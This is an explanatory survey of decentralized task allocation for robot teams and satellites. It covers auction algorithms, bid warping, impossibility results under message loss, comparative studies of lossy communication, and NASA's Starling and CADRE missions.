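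An allocation with half the best score can still involve a lot of unnecessary travel. Suppose two tasks are worth 100 points each and the shortest routes deduct 10 points for travel, so the best score is 190. An allocation that completes both tasks but scores 95 loses 105 points to travel, more than ten times the minimum. Rodriguez, Koenig and colleagues (2026), in *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems*, point out that the guarantees are much weaker when the aim is to minimize the team's total distance.

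### When bids rise and never settle

A natural way to score a task, its value minus the distance it adds to the route, violates diminishing marginal gain. Suppose robot A starts at 0 and each task is worth 20 points. A task at 5 adds 5 to the route if A has no other tasks, but only 1 if A has already claimed a task at 4, so the score for the task at 5 rises from 15 to 19. The arrival-time score in the three-robot example avoids this because A reaches 5 after travelling 5 whether or not it stops at 4.

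Bids that rise in this way can cycle forever. If B is at 9 again and the tasks are at 4 and 5, A claims the task at 4 for 16 points and then the task at 5 for 19. B claims the task at 5 for 16 and then the task at 4 for 19. When they exchange bids, each has lost its first task to the other's 19, so each must also release its second. Without the task at 4, A would earn only 15 for the task at 5, which is less than B's bid of 16, and B is likewise outbid on the task at 4. Neither robot bids, both report empty bundles, and the next round starts where the first one did, even though either robot could do both tasks by travelling 5.

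Such cycles are hard to detect because they can involve any number of tasks and agents, according to *Allowing Non-Submodular Score Functions in Distributed Task Allocation* (Johnson, Choi and colleagues, 2012). Breaking one cycle doesn't prevent the team from entering another. Choi and colleagues had suggested that an agent should never raise its bid on a task from one round to the next. In this kind of cycle, that rule ends the bidding but leaves both tasks unassigned, because a robot that has bid zero on a task can never bid on it again.

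Another workaround scores each task by its distance from the robot's starting point. This restores diminishing marginal gain, but the robot gets no credit for choosing tasks that are close together, and it tends to choose tasks near its start instead of tasks that fit its route.

The solution that Johnson and colleagues proposed is bid warping. An agent still ranks tasks by its true scores, but the bid it sends is never higher than any earlier bid in its bundle:

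bid sent = min(true score, lowest bid already in the bundle)

In the example, A and B both send 16 for each task. A wins both ties because it has the lower serial number, and does both tasks for a total distance of 5. Other agents receive only bids that could have come from a score with diminishing marginal gain, so the convergence proof applies again. The only condition on the scores is that they are repeatable.

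The drawback is that a bid no longer shows how well a task fits an agent's route. If B is replaced by a robot at 8 that can do only one task, the new robot bids 17 for the task at 5 and beats A's altered bid of 16, although A's true score was 19. The team then travels 7 instead of 5.

The guarantee on quality also weakens. Johnson and colleagues proved that the best possible total is at most 2 + ε times the team's total, where ε measures how far the scores depart from diminishing marginal gain. For scores that count travel, as in their tests, no useful value of ε exists. In their simulations, however, with 500 trials for each setting, warped bids scored as well as the methods that keep every agent's information consistent, and took far fewer rounds than a sequential auction.

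Bid warping can't help when no single task is worth starting. Suppose ten tasks worth 20 points each lie close together, 30 units from the nearest robot. The first task scores −10, so no robot bids and all ten stay unassigned, although one trip would earn nearly 170. Any method that adds one task at a time has this weakness. Researchers still use warped bids where scores are only slightly irregular. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) uses them for satellites because the program that scores observation schedules doesn't always produce diminishing gains.

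### Planning from shared data

Agents can also divide work without bidding. In implicit coordination, each agent uses shared data to compute a plan for the whole team and then carries out its own part. If all agents have the same data and program, their plans match. Johnson and colleagues note that this approach suits missions whose tasks closely constrain one another, where negotiating over bids can take a long time. They also note that such methods often don't guarantee the result.

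The plans may conflict if the agents have different information. In the earlier example, A is at 0, B is at 9 and the tasks are at 4 and −5. If A relies on an old message that puts B at −4, it computes that it should go to 4 and B to −5. B uses its own correct position and computes that it should go to 4 and A to −5. Both robots drive to 4, and neither goes to −5. Because they exchanged data but never compared plans, neither detects the conflict before they set off.

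Agents can instead exchange positions, task lists and other information until their records match, and then compute the plan. Once the robots agree that B is at 9, both find the allocation that costs 10. Johnson and colleagues warn that reaching this agreement can take a long time and a lot of data. Agents can also agree on incorrect data, such as a wrong position for B if its position sensor is faulty.

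With the bundle algorithm, A's mistake about B's position does no harm, because A's bids depend only on A's own route. Under the arrival-time score, A outbids B on both tasks and travels 13. This is worse than the best plan, but the robots still do each task exactly once. They need a common name for each task, however. If A and B detect the same target and list it under different names, they can hold identical records and still both drive to it.

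Johnson, Choi and How (2014) combined the approaches. In their hybrid algorithm, each agent predicts the plans of some of its teammates, and the team then compares plans to remove conflicts. Good predictions shorten the negotiation. When agents have different information, some predictions will be wrong, so each agent tracks its errors and discards predictions that delay agreement.

### What newer versions improve

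The clearest recent improvement is in the quality of the routes. Rodriguez and colleagues had robots bid on groups of neighbouring tasks. Each robot first linked every task to its nearest neighbour, so they all formed the same groups. A robot could then claim all or part of a group, or take tasks from another robot if it could do them more efficiently. In 4,000 simulated worlds with 5 to 20 robots, the median result was about 97% of optimal, compared with 81–84% for the original algorithm, and the robots needed no more rounds to agree. But every robot could communicate directly with every other and had a complete list of tasks, so the tests did not include the conditions that make agreement difficult.

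Rossano and colleagues dealt with rewards that depend on other robots' plans. In their disaster-relief example, several support robots would each gain by waiting near a search team that may need help, although only one will be needed. Bid warping may work poorly here because each robot's plan changes the value of the others' tasks. Their robots therefore bid the gain to the whole team and accept only the highest bid in each round. Tasks stay open so that robots can bid on them again. This gives better allocations but again requires all robots to share the same information.

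Robots can also negotiate less often. In *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Aznar, Pujol and Díez, 2026), robots start a negotiation when something important happens, such as a failed action or the discovery of an urgent task, and negotiate more often when conflicts are common. In simulation, they completed about as many tasks as robots that communicate heavily, often with a tenth of the network traffic or less.

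Computing time becomes a problem when new tasks keep arriving. *Embedded Evaluation of Task Admission Coalescing in Decentralized Multi-Robot Systems* (Lott and Honary, 2026) tested whether robots do better when they receive new tasks in batches. When tasks arrived frequently, releasing them to the hybrid algorithm in batches of four, with a maximum wait of ten seconds, cut computation by 19% and delayed the average task by only 1.4 seconds. When tasks arrived rarely, waiting for a full batch of four with no time limit added 20 to 24 seconds.

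In the same experiments, some missions stalled despite the convergence proof. When the simulation treated computation as instantaneous, all 3,000 missions finished. When it counted the time robots spent calculating, 59 of the 750 missions using the asynchronous bundle algorithm stopped making progress, although every message arrived. The proof limits the number of message rounds for a fixed set of tasks, but in these missions new tasks kept arriving, and the robots' information could go out of date while they were still working out their bids.

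## What lost messages do to an allocation

The convergence proof for the bundle algorithm assumes that every message arrives, but radio links between moving robots drop messages. Rantanen, Modares and colleagues (2018) pointed out that most planning research assumes perfect communication between nearby agents. Two results from computer science, one about lost messages and one about agents that stop working, show limits on what any protocol can achieve without that assumption.

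### Two robots and one task

The result about lost messages comes from a puzzle that Jim Gray described in 1978. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two generals camped on separate hills above an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. If General A proposes an attack at dawn, A won't attack without B's acknowledgement. B realizes this, so B won't attack without hearing that the acknowledgement arrived. No number of further acknowledgements is enough for them to attack.

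Robots face the same problem when one hands a task to another. Suppose robot A in the running example holds the tasks at 4 and −5 and asks B to take the one at 4, which would cut the total distance from 13 to 10. A should drop the task only if B takes it, and B should take it only if A drops it.

Suppose a protocol always made two robots agree, by a fixed deadline, on whether a task is handed over. Take the successful handover that needs the fewest delivered messages. The robot that sent the last of those messages never learns whether it arrived, so it goes through with the handover either way. The other robot must then do the same even if the message is lost, because the protocol guarantees agreement. The handover therefore works with one message fewer, which contradicts the choice of the fewest. The only exception would be a handover that needs no messages, which is impossible because a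 robot can't respond to a request it never received.

Halpern and Moses trace the difficulty to common knowledge, which a guaranteed joint action requires. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one of these levels. B knows what A wants after receiving the request, and A knows that B knows after receiving the acknowledgement.

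The proof still allows a protocol that prevents either dropped tasks or duplicated work, but not both. If B takes the task as soon as the request arrives, and A keeps it until it receives B's acknowledgement, at least one robot always does the task, but both may. If A instead drops the task when it sends the request, at most one robot does it, and possibly neither does.

Random choices can make disagreement rarer. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) studies a method by Varghese and Lynch that runs for R rounds. One robot picks a random number from 1 to R and includes it in its messages. Each robot counts how many levels of mutual confirmation it has reached, and the two counts never differ by more than one. A robot goes ahead if it has received the number and its count is at least that high. The robots can disagree only if their counts differ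 and the number equals the higher count, which has a probability of at most 1/R. With ten rounds, the risk is therefore up to 10%, and Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that no protocol can guarantee a lower one. The guarantee requires that the pattern of losses doesn't depend on the number, so it wouldn't hold against a jammer that could read the messages.

### An agent that may have stopped

Agents can fail to agree even if the network loses no messages. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved that no protocol can guarantee a decision if even one agent may stop without warning. Each agent in their proof starts with a 0 or a 1, and all must settle on the same value, with either value a possible outcome. In an allocation, 0 could mean that A does a task and 1 that B does it.

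The theorem depends on these assumptions:

- The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, but a message can take any length of time and arrive out of order.
- Agents can run at any speed and have no synchronized clocks, so they can't use time limits.
- An agent can't detect whether another has stopped or is only slow.
- Agents follow fixed rules and make no random choices.

The proof first shows that the agents can start in a position where either outcome is possible. It then shows that, from any such position, the network can time the delivery of the oldest waiting message so that both outcomes remain possible. If the network keeps repeating this step, it delivers every message but the agents never decide. Any protocol of this kind therefore has what Fischer and colleagues call a "window of vulnerability", a period in which one slow agent can hold up all the others indefinitely.

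Fischer and colleagues stressed that agreement is still possible in practice. The theorem doesn't apply to agents with clocks and a known limit on delays, or to agents that make random choices and need only decide with probability 1. The paper also gives a protocol for agents that may have failed before the start, which works if more than half are alive and none of those fails during the run. The bundle algorithm's convergence proof doesn't conflict with the theorem because it covers only teams whose members all keep working.

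### What to do when nothing arrives

A partition is a split of the network into groups that can't reach each other. In the three-robot example, B relayed messages between A and C. If B breaks down, A and C are in separate groups, and each has lost contact with two robots, one broken and one working. *Robust Multirobot Coordination in Dynamic Environments* (Dias, Zinck and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes communication failure from robot death, but a robot that stops receiving messages can't tell which has occurred.

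It must still act or wait. Here is what three simple rules do in the two-robot example if the link fails before A and B have divided the tasks:

| Rule when a robot hears nothing | Both robots work | B has broken down |
|---|---|---|
| Do every task | They travel 27 and do both tasks twice | A travels 13 and does both tasks |
| Wait for contact | Neither task gets done until the link returns | Neither task gets done |
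| Follow a split fixed in advance (A to −5, B to 4) | They travel 10 and do each task once | A travels 5, and nobody does the task at 4 |

The 27 is A's 13 plus B's 14, nearly three times the 10 that the best allocation needs. The fixed split avoids this waste without any messages, but it works only for tasks the robots knew about before they lost contact, and it can't replace a broken robot.

Each robot can also do its own share first and then the other's. If the link stays down, they travel 28 units in all. But they complete both tasks within the first 5 units of travel, and the link may return before they repeat any work. If B has broken down, A still completes both tasks after travelling 14 units.

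Acting without hearing from a teammate also distorts a robot's estimate of what it will achieve. In an example from *Greedy Decentralized Auction-based Task Allocation for Multi-Agent Systems* (2021), two of four agents have no direct link to each other. Both choose the same task, and each expects the whole reward although they will have to split it, so the sum of their estimates would overstate the team's result.

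A larger team can allow a group to reassign tasks only if it contains more than half of the robots. Two separate groups can't both have a majority, so they can't both reassign the same task. If A loses contact with B and C, those two can divide up A's tasks, but A must stop work before they start on them, which is hard to arrange without the link. If no group has a majority, as when a team of two splits or three robots all lose contact with one another, no tasks can be reassigned.

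### Acknowledgements, timeouts and expiring claims

An acknowledgement lets a robot repeat a message until it hears that a copy arrived. Suppose the link drops half of all messages at random, A sends its request five times, and B acknowledges every copy it receives. The chance that no copy reaches B is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The chance that A hears no acknowledgement is 0.75⁵, or about 24%, because an attempt succeeds only if both the request and its acknowledgement arrive. In about 21% of cases, then, B has taken the task and A can't tell. Ten attempts reduce this to under 6%. More attempts reduce it further but never to zero, and they don't help during a partition.

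With a timeout, A stops waiting once B has been silent for a set period, treats it as broken, and takes over its tasks. This prevents one broken robot from stalling the team, but A will sometimes take over from a robot that is only slow or out of range, and the two can end up doing the same work. Lengthening the timeout reduces this duplication but leaves a broken robot's tasks idle for longer.

An expiring claim also gives the silent robot a time to stop. Suppose B's claim to the task at 4 lasts 60 seconds unless B renews it. When A acknowledges a renewal, B counts the 60 seconds from when it sent the renewal, while A counts them from when the renewal arrived. If the link then fails, B's time runs out first, so B stops before A takes over, as long as their clocks run at the same speed and B can stop at once. A can wait a little longer before taking over in case the clocks differ slightly.

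When claims expire, even a working robot has to give up its task if it loses contact. If A has broken down, B's claim still expires and nobody takes over. Expiry also can't undo the work B has already done, so A may repeat part of it. Longer claims survive brief interruptions but delay the takeover when B has actually failed.

### How auctions degrade

An auction that works well over a good communication link may not be the best choice over a poor one. *Auctions for Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Communication Limited Environments* (Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge, 2020) compared six auctions in which messages between the auctioneer and the bidders could be lost. Three were the parallel, sequential and combinatorial auctions described earlier. A fourth, G-Prim, generalizes a method that grows each robot's set of tasks outward from its position like the branches of a tree. The other two repeat an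 auction over several rounds.

Otte and colleagues tested the auctions in simulation, with links ranging from perfect to nonexistent, and on real quadrotors. The simulations used two models of loss. In the Bernoulli model, each message has the same chance of being lost, independent of the others. In the Gilbert–Elliott model, the link switches between a good and a bad state, so losses come in bursts. The researchers also calculated the expected results mathematically for some cases with randomly drawn bids and independent losses.

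Many of the auctions performed about equally well with perfect communication but declined in different ways as the link got worse, so the best auction depended on link quality. G-Prim and its repeated version did relatively well when communication was poor. Multi-round auctions generally improved when the auctioneer sent the names of earlier winners again in later rounds, which gives a robot that missed its award another chance to receive it.

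The auctioneer in these tests is itself a robot, and it visits any location for which it receives no acknowledgement. If the winner received the award and only the acknowledgement was lost, both robots go. If each message is lost with probability p, this happens for a given award with probability p(1 − p). The risk is highest, at one in four, when half of all messages are lost. At higher loss rates, duplicated visits become rarer because fewer winners receive their awards, and the auctioneer does more of the work alone. A low number of duplicates can therefore mean that the link is very good or that it has almost stopped working.

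### Six methods under three kinds of loss

Teams without an auctioneer also differ in how well they cope. In September 2026, Lott and Honary published *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, which compares six methods:

- the one-task consensus-based auction
- the asynchronous bundle algorithm
- Performance Impact, in which robots compare how much each task adds to a route, and a robot that loses a task keeps its later ones and recalculates their costs
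- the hybrid algorithm, which relies on predicting teammates' plans
- clone matching, in which each robot makes several copies of every robot in its records and computes the cheapest way to match copies to tasks
- a genetic algorithm, in which each robot keeps 30 plans for the whole team, repeatedly combines and alters them, and exchanges improved routes with the others

In the main experiment, four robots had to visit ten targets on a 19-by-19 grid. Lott and Honary tested 500 layouts under 25 communication conditions. One condition had perfect communication, and the other 24 covered eight severity levels for each of three loss models. Some methods needed separate settings for total travel and for the longest route, which brought the count to 112,500 simulations.

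Two of the models were Bernoulli loss, in which each message is lost independently, and Gilbert–Elliott loss, in which losses come in bursts. Both were tested at rates from 5% to 70%. With the burst settings used, a link that loses half its messages loses ten in a row on average once a burst begins, compared with two under independent loss. Sending a message five times in quick succession helps much less during such a burst. The third model, Rayleigh fading, makes losses more likely as robots move apart.

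These are the averages over the 24 conditions with losses, in grid steps:

| Method | Longest route | Total travel |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 24.49 | 67.22 |
| Clone matching | 24.78 | 89.99 |
| Hybrid algorithm | 25.12 | 66.95 |
| One-task auction | 26.02 | 96.42 |
| Asynchronous bundle algorithm | 26.91 | 95.73 |
| Performance Impact | 29.05 | 105.92 |

Lost messages changed how the six algorithms ranked on total travel. With perfect communication, Performance Impact had the third-lowest total, at 62.54 steps. When messages were lost, its average was 69% higher, the worst of the six. The genetic algorithm's total rose by only 25%, from 53.75 steps.

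Much of the extra travel came from duplicate visits. A robot removes a target from its list when it reaches the target or receives a report that another robot has reached it. If the report is lost, the robot may visit a target that another robot has already visited. With the settings for low total travel, the genetic algorithm averaged 1.150 duplicate visits per mission, the hybrid algorithm 1.276 and Performance Impact 3.412. With the settings for a short longest route, the genetic algorithm averaged 1.353, the hybrid algorithm 1.354 and clone matching 1.713. The simulated missions continued until the robots had reached every target between them, so lost messages caused wasted travel but never left targets unvisited.

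A separate test measured whether robots could agree before they moved. Lott and Honary gave five of the methods the same ten-target problems and up to 500 rounds of messages for each. They called an allocation viable if every target appeared on exactly one robot's route. It was stable if it stayed the same for three checks in a row and then for ten more rounds. They left out the one-task auction because it can't assign ten targets to four robots at once. Each cell below gives the number of viable allocations out of 100 attempts, followed by the number of stable ones:

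| Method | Every message arrives | Half of messages lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid algorithm | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Clone matching | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Asynchronous bundle algorithm | 100 / 98 | 35 / 9 |
| Performance Impact | 97 / 70 | 18 / 3 |
| Genetic algorithm | 100 / 100 | 5 / 4 |

The bundle algorithm and Performance Impact often reached a complete allocation and then lost it. In the versions of both methods used in the main experiment, robots send changes or updated claims instead of a full shared record, so a robot that misses a message may not receive that information later. This may explain part of the failure, and it would fit Otte and colleagues' finding that repeating the winners' names helped.

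The genetic algorithm usually failed before it reached a complete allocation. Its robots sent whole plans in pieces and accepted a plan only if every piece arrived. At 50% loss, a plan in five pieces, each sent once, would arrive complete only 3% of the time. The algorithm's median computing time fell from 1.35 seconds to 0.70 because the robots had fewer plans to process, so an operator who looked only at computing time could mistake the failure for an improvement.

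Clone matching got a perfect score without sending any allocation messages in this test, so message loss could not affect it. Every robot started with the same list of targets and starting positions and ran the same calculation, so their plans matched, as with the implicit coordination described in the previous section. In the moving missions, robots had to learn one another's positions over the unreliable link, and clone matching then produced more duplicate visits than the hybrid algorithm.

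The hybrid algorithm did exchange claims in the agreement test, so its score is better evidence of tolerance to loss. But it too started with complete and correct information, which made teammates' plans easier to predict. In their companion study of bundle length, Lott and Honary suggest that the hybrid algorithm depends less on each message because every robot reconstructs part of the allocation itself. They also found that lost messages change the best bundle length for the other methods. When messages are lost, the bundle algorithm and Performance Impact have their lowest total travel if each robot claims only two tasks at a time, while the hybrid algorithm still benefits from longer bundles.

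Robots could still carry out a mission well without agreeing on an allocation in advance. The genetic algorithm almost never produced a stable allocation when 50% of messages were lost, but when robots could move and revise their plans, the longest route any robot took was shorter on average than with the other methods. If visits are safe to repeat, robots can work with inconsistent records and correct them as reports arrive. They can't do this for a task that must not start until everyone agrees.

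The simulation also protected the robots from collisions caused by lost messages. Before each move, a robot announced the cell it would enter next, and the software blocked conflicting moves. These announcements could arrive late but were never lost. On a real radio, they would be lost along with the other messages, just when lost reports were sending two robots to the same target. The grid had no obstacles, and computation took no simulated time, although the stalled missions described in the previous section show that computing delays can matter.

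The earlier *Comparison of Distributed Task Allocation Algorithms Considering Non-Ideal Communication Factors* (Cao, Long and colleagues, 2025) ranked the methods differently. Cao and colleagues tested six methods for drones that visit targets, with lost messages, delays and bit errors, which corrupt a message's contents. The original bundle algorithm was the most reliable and efficient when the drones agreed on an allocation before the mission. In this test the drones exchanged messages in step, while Lott and Honary used the asynchronous version, which may explain some of the difference. The studies also simulated different faults, so neither ranking is likely to hold for every network.

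Cao and colleagues found that, during missions, the bundle algorithm gave the best allocations, but a method based on one-to-one matching, which clone matching extends, was more reliable in harsh conditions. This finding supports the idea that robots need fewer messages to stay coordinated if each can compute the allocation from information they already share.

Bit errors caused conflicting allocations in tests. A single wrong bit can turn a bid of 15 into 31, which could make another robot give up a task it should have won. A checksum, a short code calculated from the message, lets the receiver detect most such errors and discard the message. The robots can then treat the message as lost and send it again. A checksum doesn't protect against a robot that deliberately sends a false bid, because that robot can calculate a correct checksum for it.

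### When doing a task twice does harm

For many tasks, sending a second robot wastes only fuel and time, as when two drones photograph the same field. Other tasks do damage when repeated, such as giving a patient a dose of medicine or adding a chemical to a tank. Even a task that is harmless to repeat can become dangerous if it brings two robots to the same place. In the two-robot example, if both robots do every task, A reaches the task at 4 after travelling 4 units and B reaches it after travelling 5, and they have no working link to warn each other.

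The choice between acting and waiting can therefore differ from task to task. Suppose a silent robot has failed with probability q, and that it is doing its task if it hasn't failed. Let U be the harm if nobody does the task and D the harm if two robots do it. Waiting has an expected harm of q × U, and acting has an expected harm of (1 − q) × D, so another robot should take over if:

q × U > (1 − q) × D

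If one in ten robots that go silent has actually failed, it is worthwhile for another robot to take over a silent robot's task only when leaving the task undone is more than nine times as bad as doing it twice. That may be true of searching for survivors, but it often isn't true of giving a dose of medicine. The robots can't work out how bad each outcome is from their travel costs, so the operator has to give them those values before losing contact.

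Designers can also make repetition safer by having each robot inspect the site before it starts and leave if the work is already done. B would still waste its trip to 4, but it wouldn't repeat the task. This works only if the first robot has finished and its work leaves a visible trace. A patient who has swallowed a pill looks the same as one who hasn't, so the second robot would need a record at the bedside, such as a dispenser that releases each numbered dose only once.

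## Satellites and lunar rovers that divide work without the ground

Earth-observing satellites mostly divide up observations, deciding which satellite photographs which place and on which pass. A satellite in low orbit sees a given place for only a few minutes at a time, and it can miss nearby targets while its camera points at another. The value of a picture also depends on what the other satellites photograph, since a second image of the same place a minute later adds little.

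Operators have traditionally planned this work on the ground. A ground planner has every customer's requests and a large computer, and people can check the plan before sending it. But a new plan can reach a satellite too late. Suppose one satellite spots a fire at noon, and another will pass over the fire at 12:20 but has no contact with a ground station until 12:40. Ground planners can't redirect the second satellite in time, even if they hear about the fire at once. The satellites can arrange the change themselves if they have a radio link to each other.

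Even a single spacecraft benefits from planning on board. In *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon*, Rabideau, Dhamani and colleagues (2025) describe NASA's EO-1 satellite, whose software detected lava flows, floods and clouds in new images and then changed its upcoming observations. They also report that the Perseverance rover can be idle up to 28% of the time when people on Earth plan its work.

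Rare contacts affect how satellites can coordinate, too. An auction that needs hundreds of rounds of messages is hard to finish if the bidders can reach each other only briefly. Rabideau and colleagues sort the available methods by who does the planning:

- One central planner treats the whole team as a single machine.
- The agents elect a leader, which plans for everyone.
- The agents bid for tasks or broadcast their claims.
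- Each agent plans for the whole team from shared data (the implicit coordination described earlier).
- Each agent follows simple rules based on what its neighbours do.

Researchers have published many methods of each kind, but few were ready for a real mission. NASA's Starling satellites have tested planning from shared data in orbit, and its CADRE rovers will test an elected leader on the Moon.

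### Starling: the same problem solved on every satellite

Starling is a group of four satellites, each about the size of two stacked cereal boxes. They launched in July 2023 into an orbit about 575 kilometres high and flew 60 to 100 kilometres apart for much of the mission. *Starling CubeSat Swarm Technology Demonstration Flight Results* (Miller, Adams and colleagues, 2024) describes the main mission, which ended in May 2024.

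In the experiment on dividing work, the satellites studied the ionosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere that contains electrically charged gas. The gas delays GPS signals, and a receiver that compares two frequencies can estimate how many electrons lie along a signal's path. Each satellite could see several GPS satellites at once. The team limited how many signals each could use, so the satellites had to coordinate their choices. They did this in four steps, about once a second:

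1. Each satellite uses its own data to estimate the value of each GPS signal it can see. A signal can be valuable because it crosses an interesting region (exploiting) or because it crosses one the satellites know little about (exploring).
2. It sends these values to the others by radio.
3. It combines its own values with those it has received and computes the best plan for the whole group.
4. It uses the signals that the plan assigns to it.

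The third step is an optimization problem made up of yes-or-no choices. Write r(s, g) for the value of having satellite s use GPS signal g, and let x(s, g) be 1 if the plan includes that choice and 0 if it doesn't. In simplified form, each satellite looks for the plan that makes this total as large as possible:

total value = Σ r(s, g) × x(s, g)

Each satellite may use only a limited number of signals. The plan can also allow only one satellite per signal to avoid duplication. Starling's software could also have several satellites observe one feature from different angles.

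Suppose satellites P and Q can each use one signal, and duplicates are worth nothing extra:

| | Signal 1 | Signal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to P | 5 | 4 |
| Value to Q | 5 | 1 |

If they chose separately, both would use signal 1. With the full table, both compute that P should use signal 2 and Q signal 1, for a total of 9. If signal 2 then becomes worth 8 to Q, Q computes a new plan in which it takes signal 2 and P takes signal 1, for a total of 13. Until Q's message arrives, P follows the old plan, so both use signal 2, leaving signal 1 unused.

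Interruptions like this were common in flight. Miller and colleagues count the satellites as in consensus only when all of them have the same plan, which was true in 893 of the 2,709 one-second cycles they report, about a third. The satellites lost agreement when the values changed, when different GPS satellites came into view, or when the network changed. They regained it in 2.04 seconds on average and 46 seconds at worst, against a goal of five minutes.

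The 2.04-second average is ambiguous. If it is the average length of an interruption, the 1,816 cycles of disagreement make about 890 interruptions, and the satellites would have agreed for only about one second at a time. If the average also counts consecutive cycles of agreement as gaps of zero seconds, there were fewer interruptions, and each lasted longer. The interval also lasted 5,741 seconds by clock time, and Miller and colleagues don't explain why they count only 2,709 cycles. Missing data may be the reason, since the satellites didn't send down their records in order.

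Disagreement did little harm in this experiment because a poor choice lost no measurements. The satellites sent all their GPS data to the ground whichever signals the software chose, so that the team could compare the choices with the best possible ones. The flight paper shows how quickly the satellites agreed, but detailed measures of performance are in companion papers.

The radio links were also very good. Miller and colleagues put the network's reliability at well over 90%, and the satellites were usually all in direct range of one another. The team had to switch off one of the two antenna units on the middle satellite to test relaying. The flight therefore provides little evidence about how planning from shared data would cope with the heavy losses described in the previous section.

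Only three satellites took part. A hardware fault limited what Starling-1's radio could receive from the ground, so it never got the software update that the experiment required. The other satellites could send it files, but files larger than about 50 kilobytes often failed to arrive intact. The update was too large to send this way, so the satellites still depended on the ground for matching software.

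NASA tested an updated version of the software in summer 2025. Miller and colleagues had planned for it to control hardware as well. It would switch the satellites' radios, which use a lot of power, on and off based on what the satellites observed.

### Planning maneuvers from orbit

A bad maneuver can do more harm than a poor choice of GPS signal, because it wastes fuel and can cause a collision instead of just wasting a measurement. In Starling's maneuver experiment, the satellites were to plan their own engine burns to stay in formation, while NASA kept the final decision on the ground.

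Each run took 48 hours. The satellites prepared a plan about an hour before the first ground contact of the day and then sent it down. Staff checked it for close approaches to other objects and, if they approved it, uploaded permission 24 hours after the satellites had made the plan. The plan could change a satellite's speed by at most 0.6 metres per second in total and 0.292 metres per second per burn.

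No plan led to an engine burn during the main mission. The first, on 1 February 2024, called for a total velocity change of 4.56 metres per second, more than seven times the limit. Later plans called for about 1.20 metres per second, still twice the limit, and in March the software stopped producing plans.

While looking for the cause, the team found that the software was misjudging the tilt and orientation of the orbits. The error seemed to arise when the software converted positions from coordinates that rotate with the Earth to coordinates fixed relative to distant objects in space. The team tried to correct the error but could not, so they switched to a different type of message from the GPS receiver. The software then produced plans that met every requirement. But in rehearsals, with the payload's control of the satellite disabled, the software sent its commands at the wrong times.

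The speed limits blocked bad plans before anyone knew what was wrong with them. They couldn't catch the timing fault, because the plans were within the limits by then, and only a rehearsal revealed it. Comparing plans between satellites might have missed both faults, since all the satellites could have shared them.

Controllers on the ground kept the formation together by sending maneuver commands. According to NASA's overview of the mission, revised in March 2026, the experiment carried out maneuvers from on board during this phase, but Miller and colleagues state in the flight results that the onboard plans "could not be executed". NASA's slides on the lessons of the mission list coordinated maneuvers among the remaining gaps.

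### Who moves when two satellites may collide

During the extended mission, a Starling satellite planned and carried out its own maneuver in a test with SpaceX's Starlink constellation. When two satellites approach each other and both can maneuver, their operators have to assign the task of moving to one of them. It usually matters little which one moves, but if neither does, they may collide, and if both do, they may steer into each other.

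NASA and SpaceX had avoided the problem with a fixed rule. SpaceX always moved its satellite, and NASA announced its maneuvers at least 24 hours ahead and then kept to them. Hejduk, Miller and colleagues explain in *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* why such rules fail when both fleets plan their own maneuvers at short notice. The US Space Force checked for close approaches every eight hours, but a Starlink satellite typically maneuvered within about five hours of settling its plan. Two such fleets could therefore each change course before learning the other's plan.

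Hejduk and colleagues considered a rule that would accept a new flight path only if it kept clear of all paths already on file. The rule would make whoever filed next responsible for moving, so an operator could push the work onto others by filing less often. A central authority could assign the moves instead, but operators would have to disclose private details of their constellations, and countries would have to accept its decisions. The authority would also have no way to make a satellite move.

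The design they chose works more like a notice board. Operators send their planned paths to a computer on the ground, which checks each new path against the others, ideally in under a minute. If two satellites will pass too close, the computer notifies both operators and posts the case with one of three labels:

- *None*: neither operator has taken a position.
- *Claimed*: one operator has agreed to move and will file a new path, and the other should keep to its existing one.
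- *Refused*: an operator has declined, perhaps because its satellite can't maneuver or because too little time remains.

The board shows operators when nobody has taken responsibility, but if both refuse to act, it can't make either of them move its satellite. Hejduk and colleagues rely on the operators' interest in avoiding a collision, and on licensing agencies that can examine the records afterwards.

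In their planned test, staff would monitor the system and could shut it off with a kill switch. The test would use close approaches with a collision risk too low to normally require action, and people would handle any serious one manually.

NASA reports that Starling accepted responsibility through the SpaceX-built screening service, then autonomously planned and carried out a maneuver that resolved a close approach with a Starlink satellite. NASA's later overview calls the event a "conjunction simulation test". Neither account describes any bargaining over which satellite should move, and NASA uses "autonomously" only for what happened after Starling accepted. The test is better evidence that a satellite can carry out an agreed move than that two satellites can decide between themselves which should move.

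In early 2026, SpaceX announced that more than a dozen operators had tried the service and that others could join that spring.

### CADRE: electing a leader on the Moon

CADRE consists of three suitcase-sized rovers and a base station that draws power from their lander. The rovers are supposed to map part of the Moon's Reiner Gamma region and then drive in formation while studying the ground below with radar.

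Radio links on the Moon will be less predictable than Starling's, because obstacles and disturbed soil can interfere with them. That makes planning from shared data riskier, and Rabideau and colleagues expect the resulting conflicts to be hard to diagnose. One agent therefore plans for the whole team. Operators on Earth could choose that agent, but they may be out of contact when it fails or overheats.

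The team holds an election every ten seconds. Albee, Bhamidipati and colleagues (2024), in *Lunar Leader*, describe its two stages:

1. Each agent starts as a group of one. Groups merge along the links between them until a single tree of links connects every agent within reach. This leaves one agent at the root of the tree, which they call the appointer.
2. The appointer asks every agent for a health score, which in tests combined battery charge and processor temperature. Each agent passes the best score it has seen back towards the root. The appointer then names the agent with the best score as leader.

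The first stage finds an agent that all the others recognize, and the second finds one that is fit to do the planning, which uses power and produces heat. If the agents' clocks drift apart, messages from one election could get mixed into the next, so each election starts with a quiet period in which agents send nothing and discard old messages.

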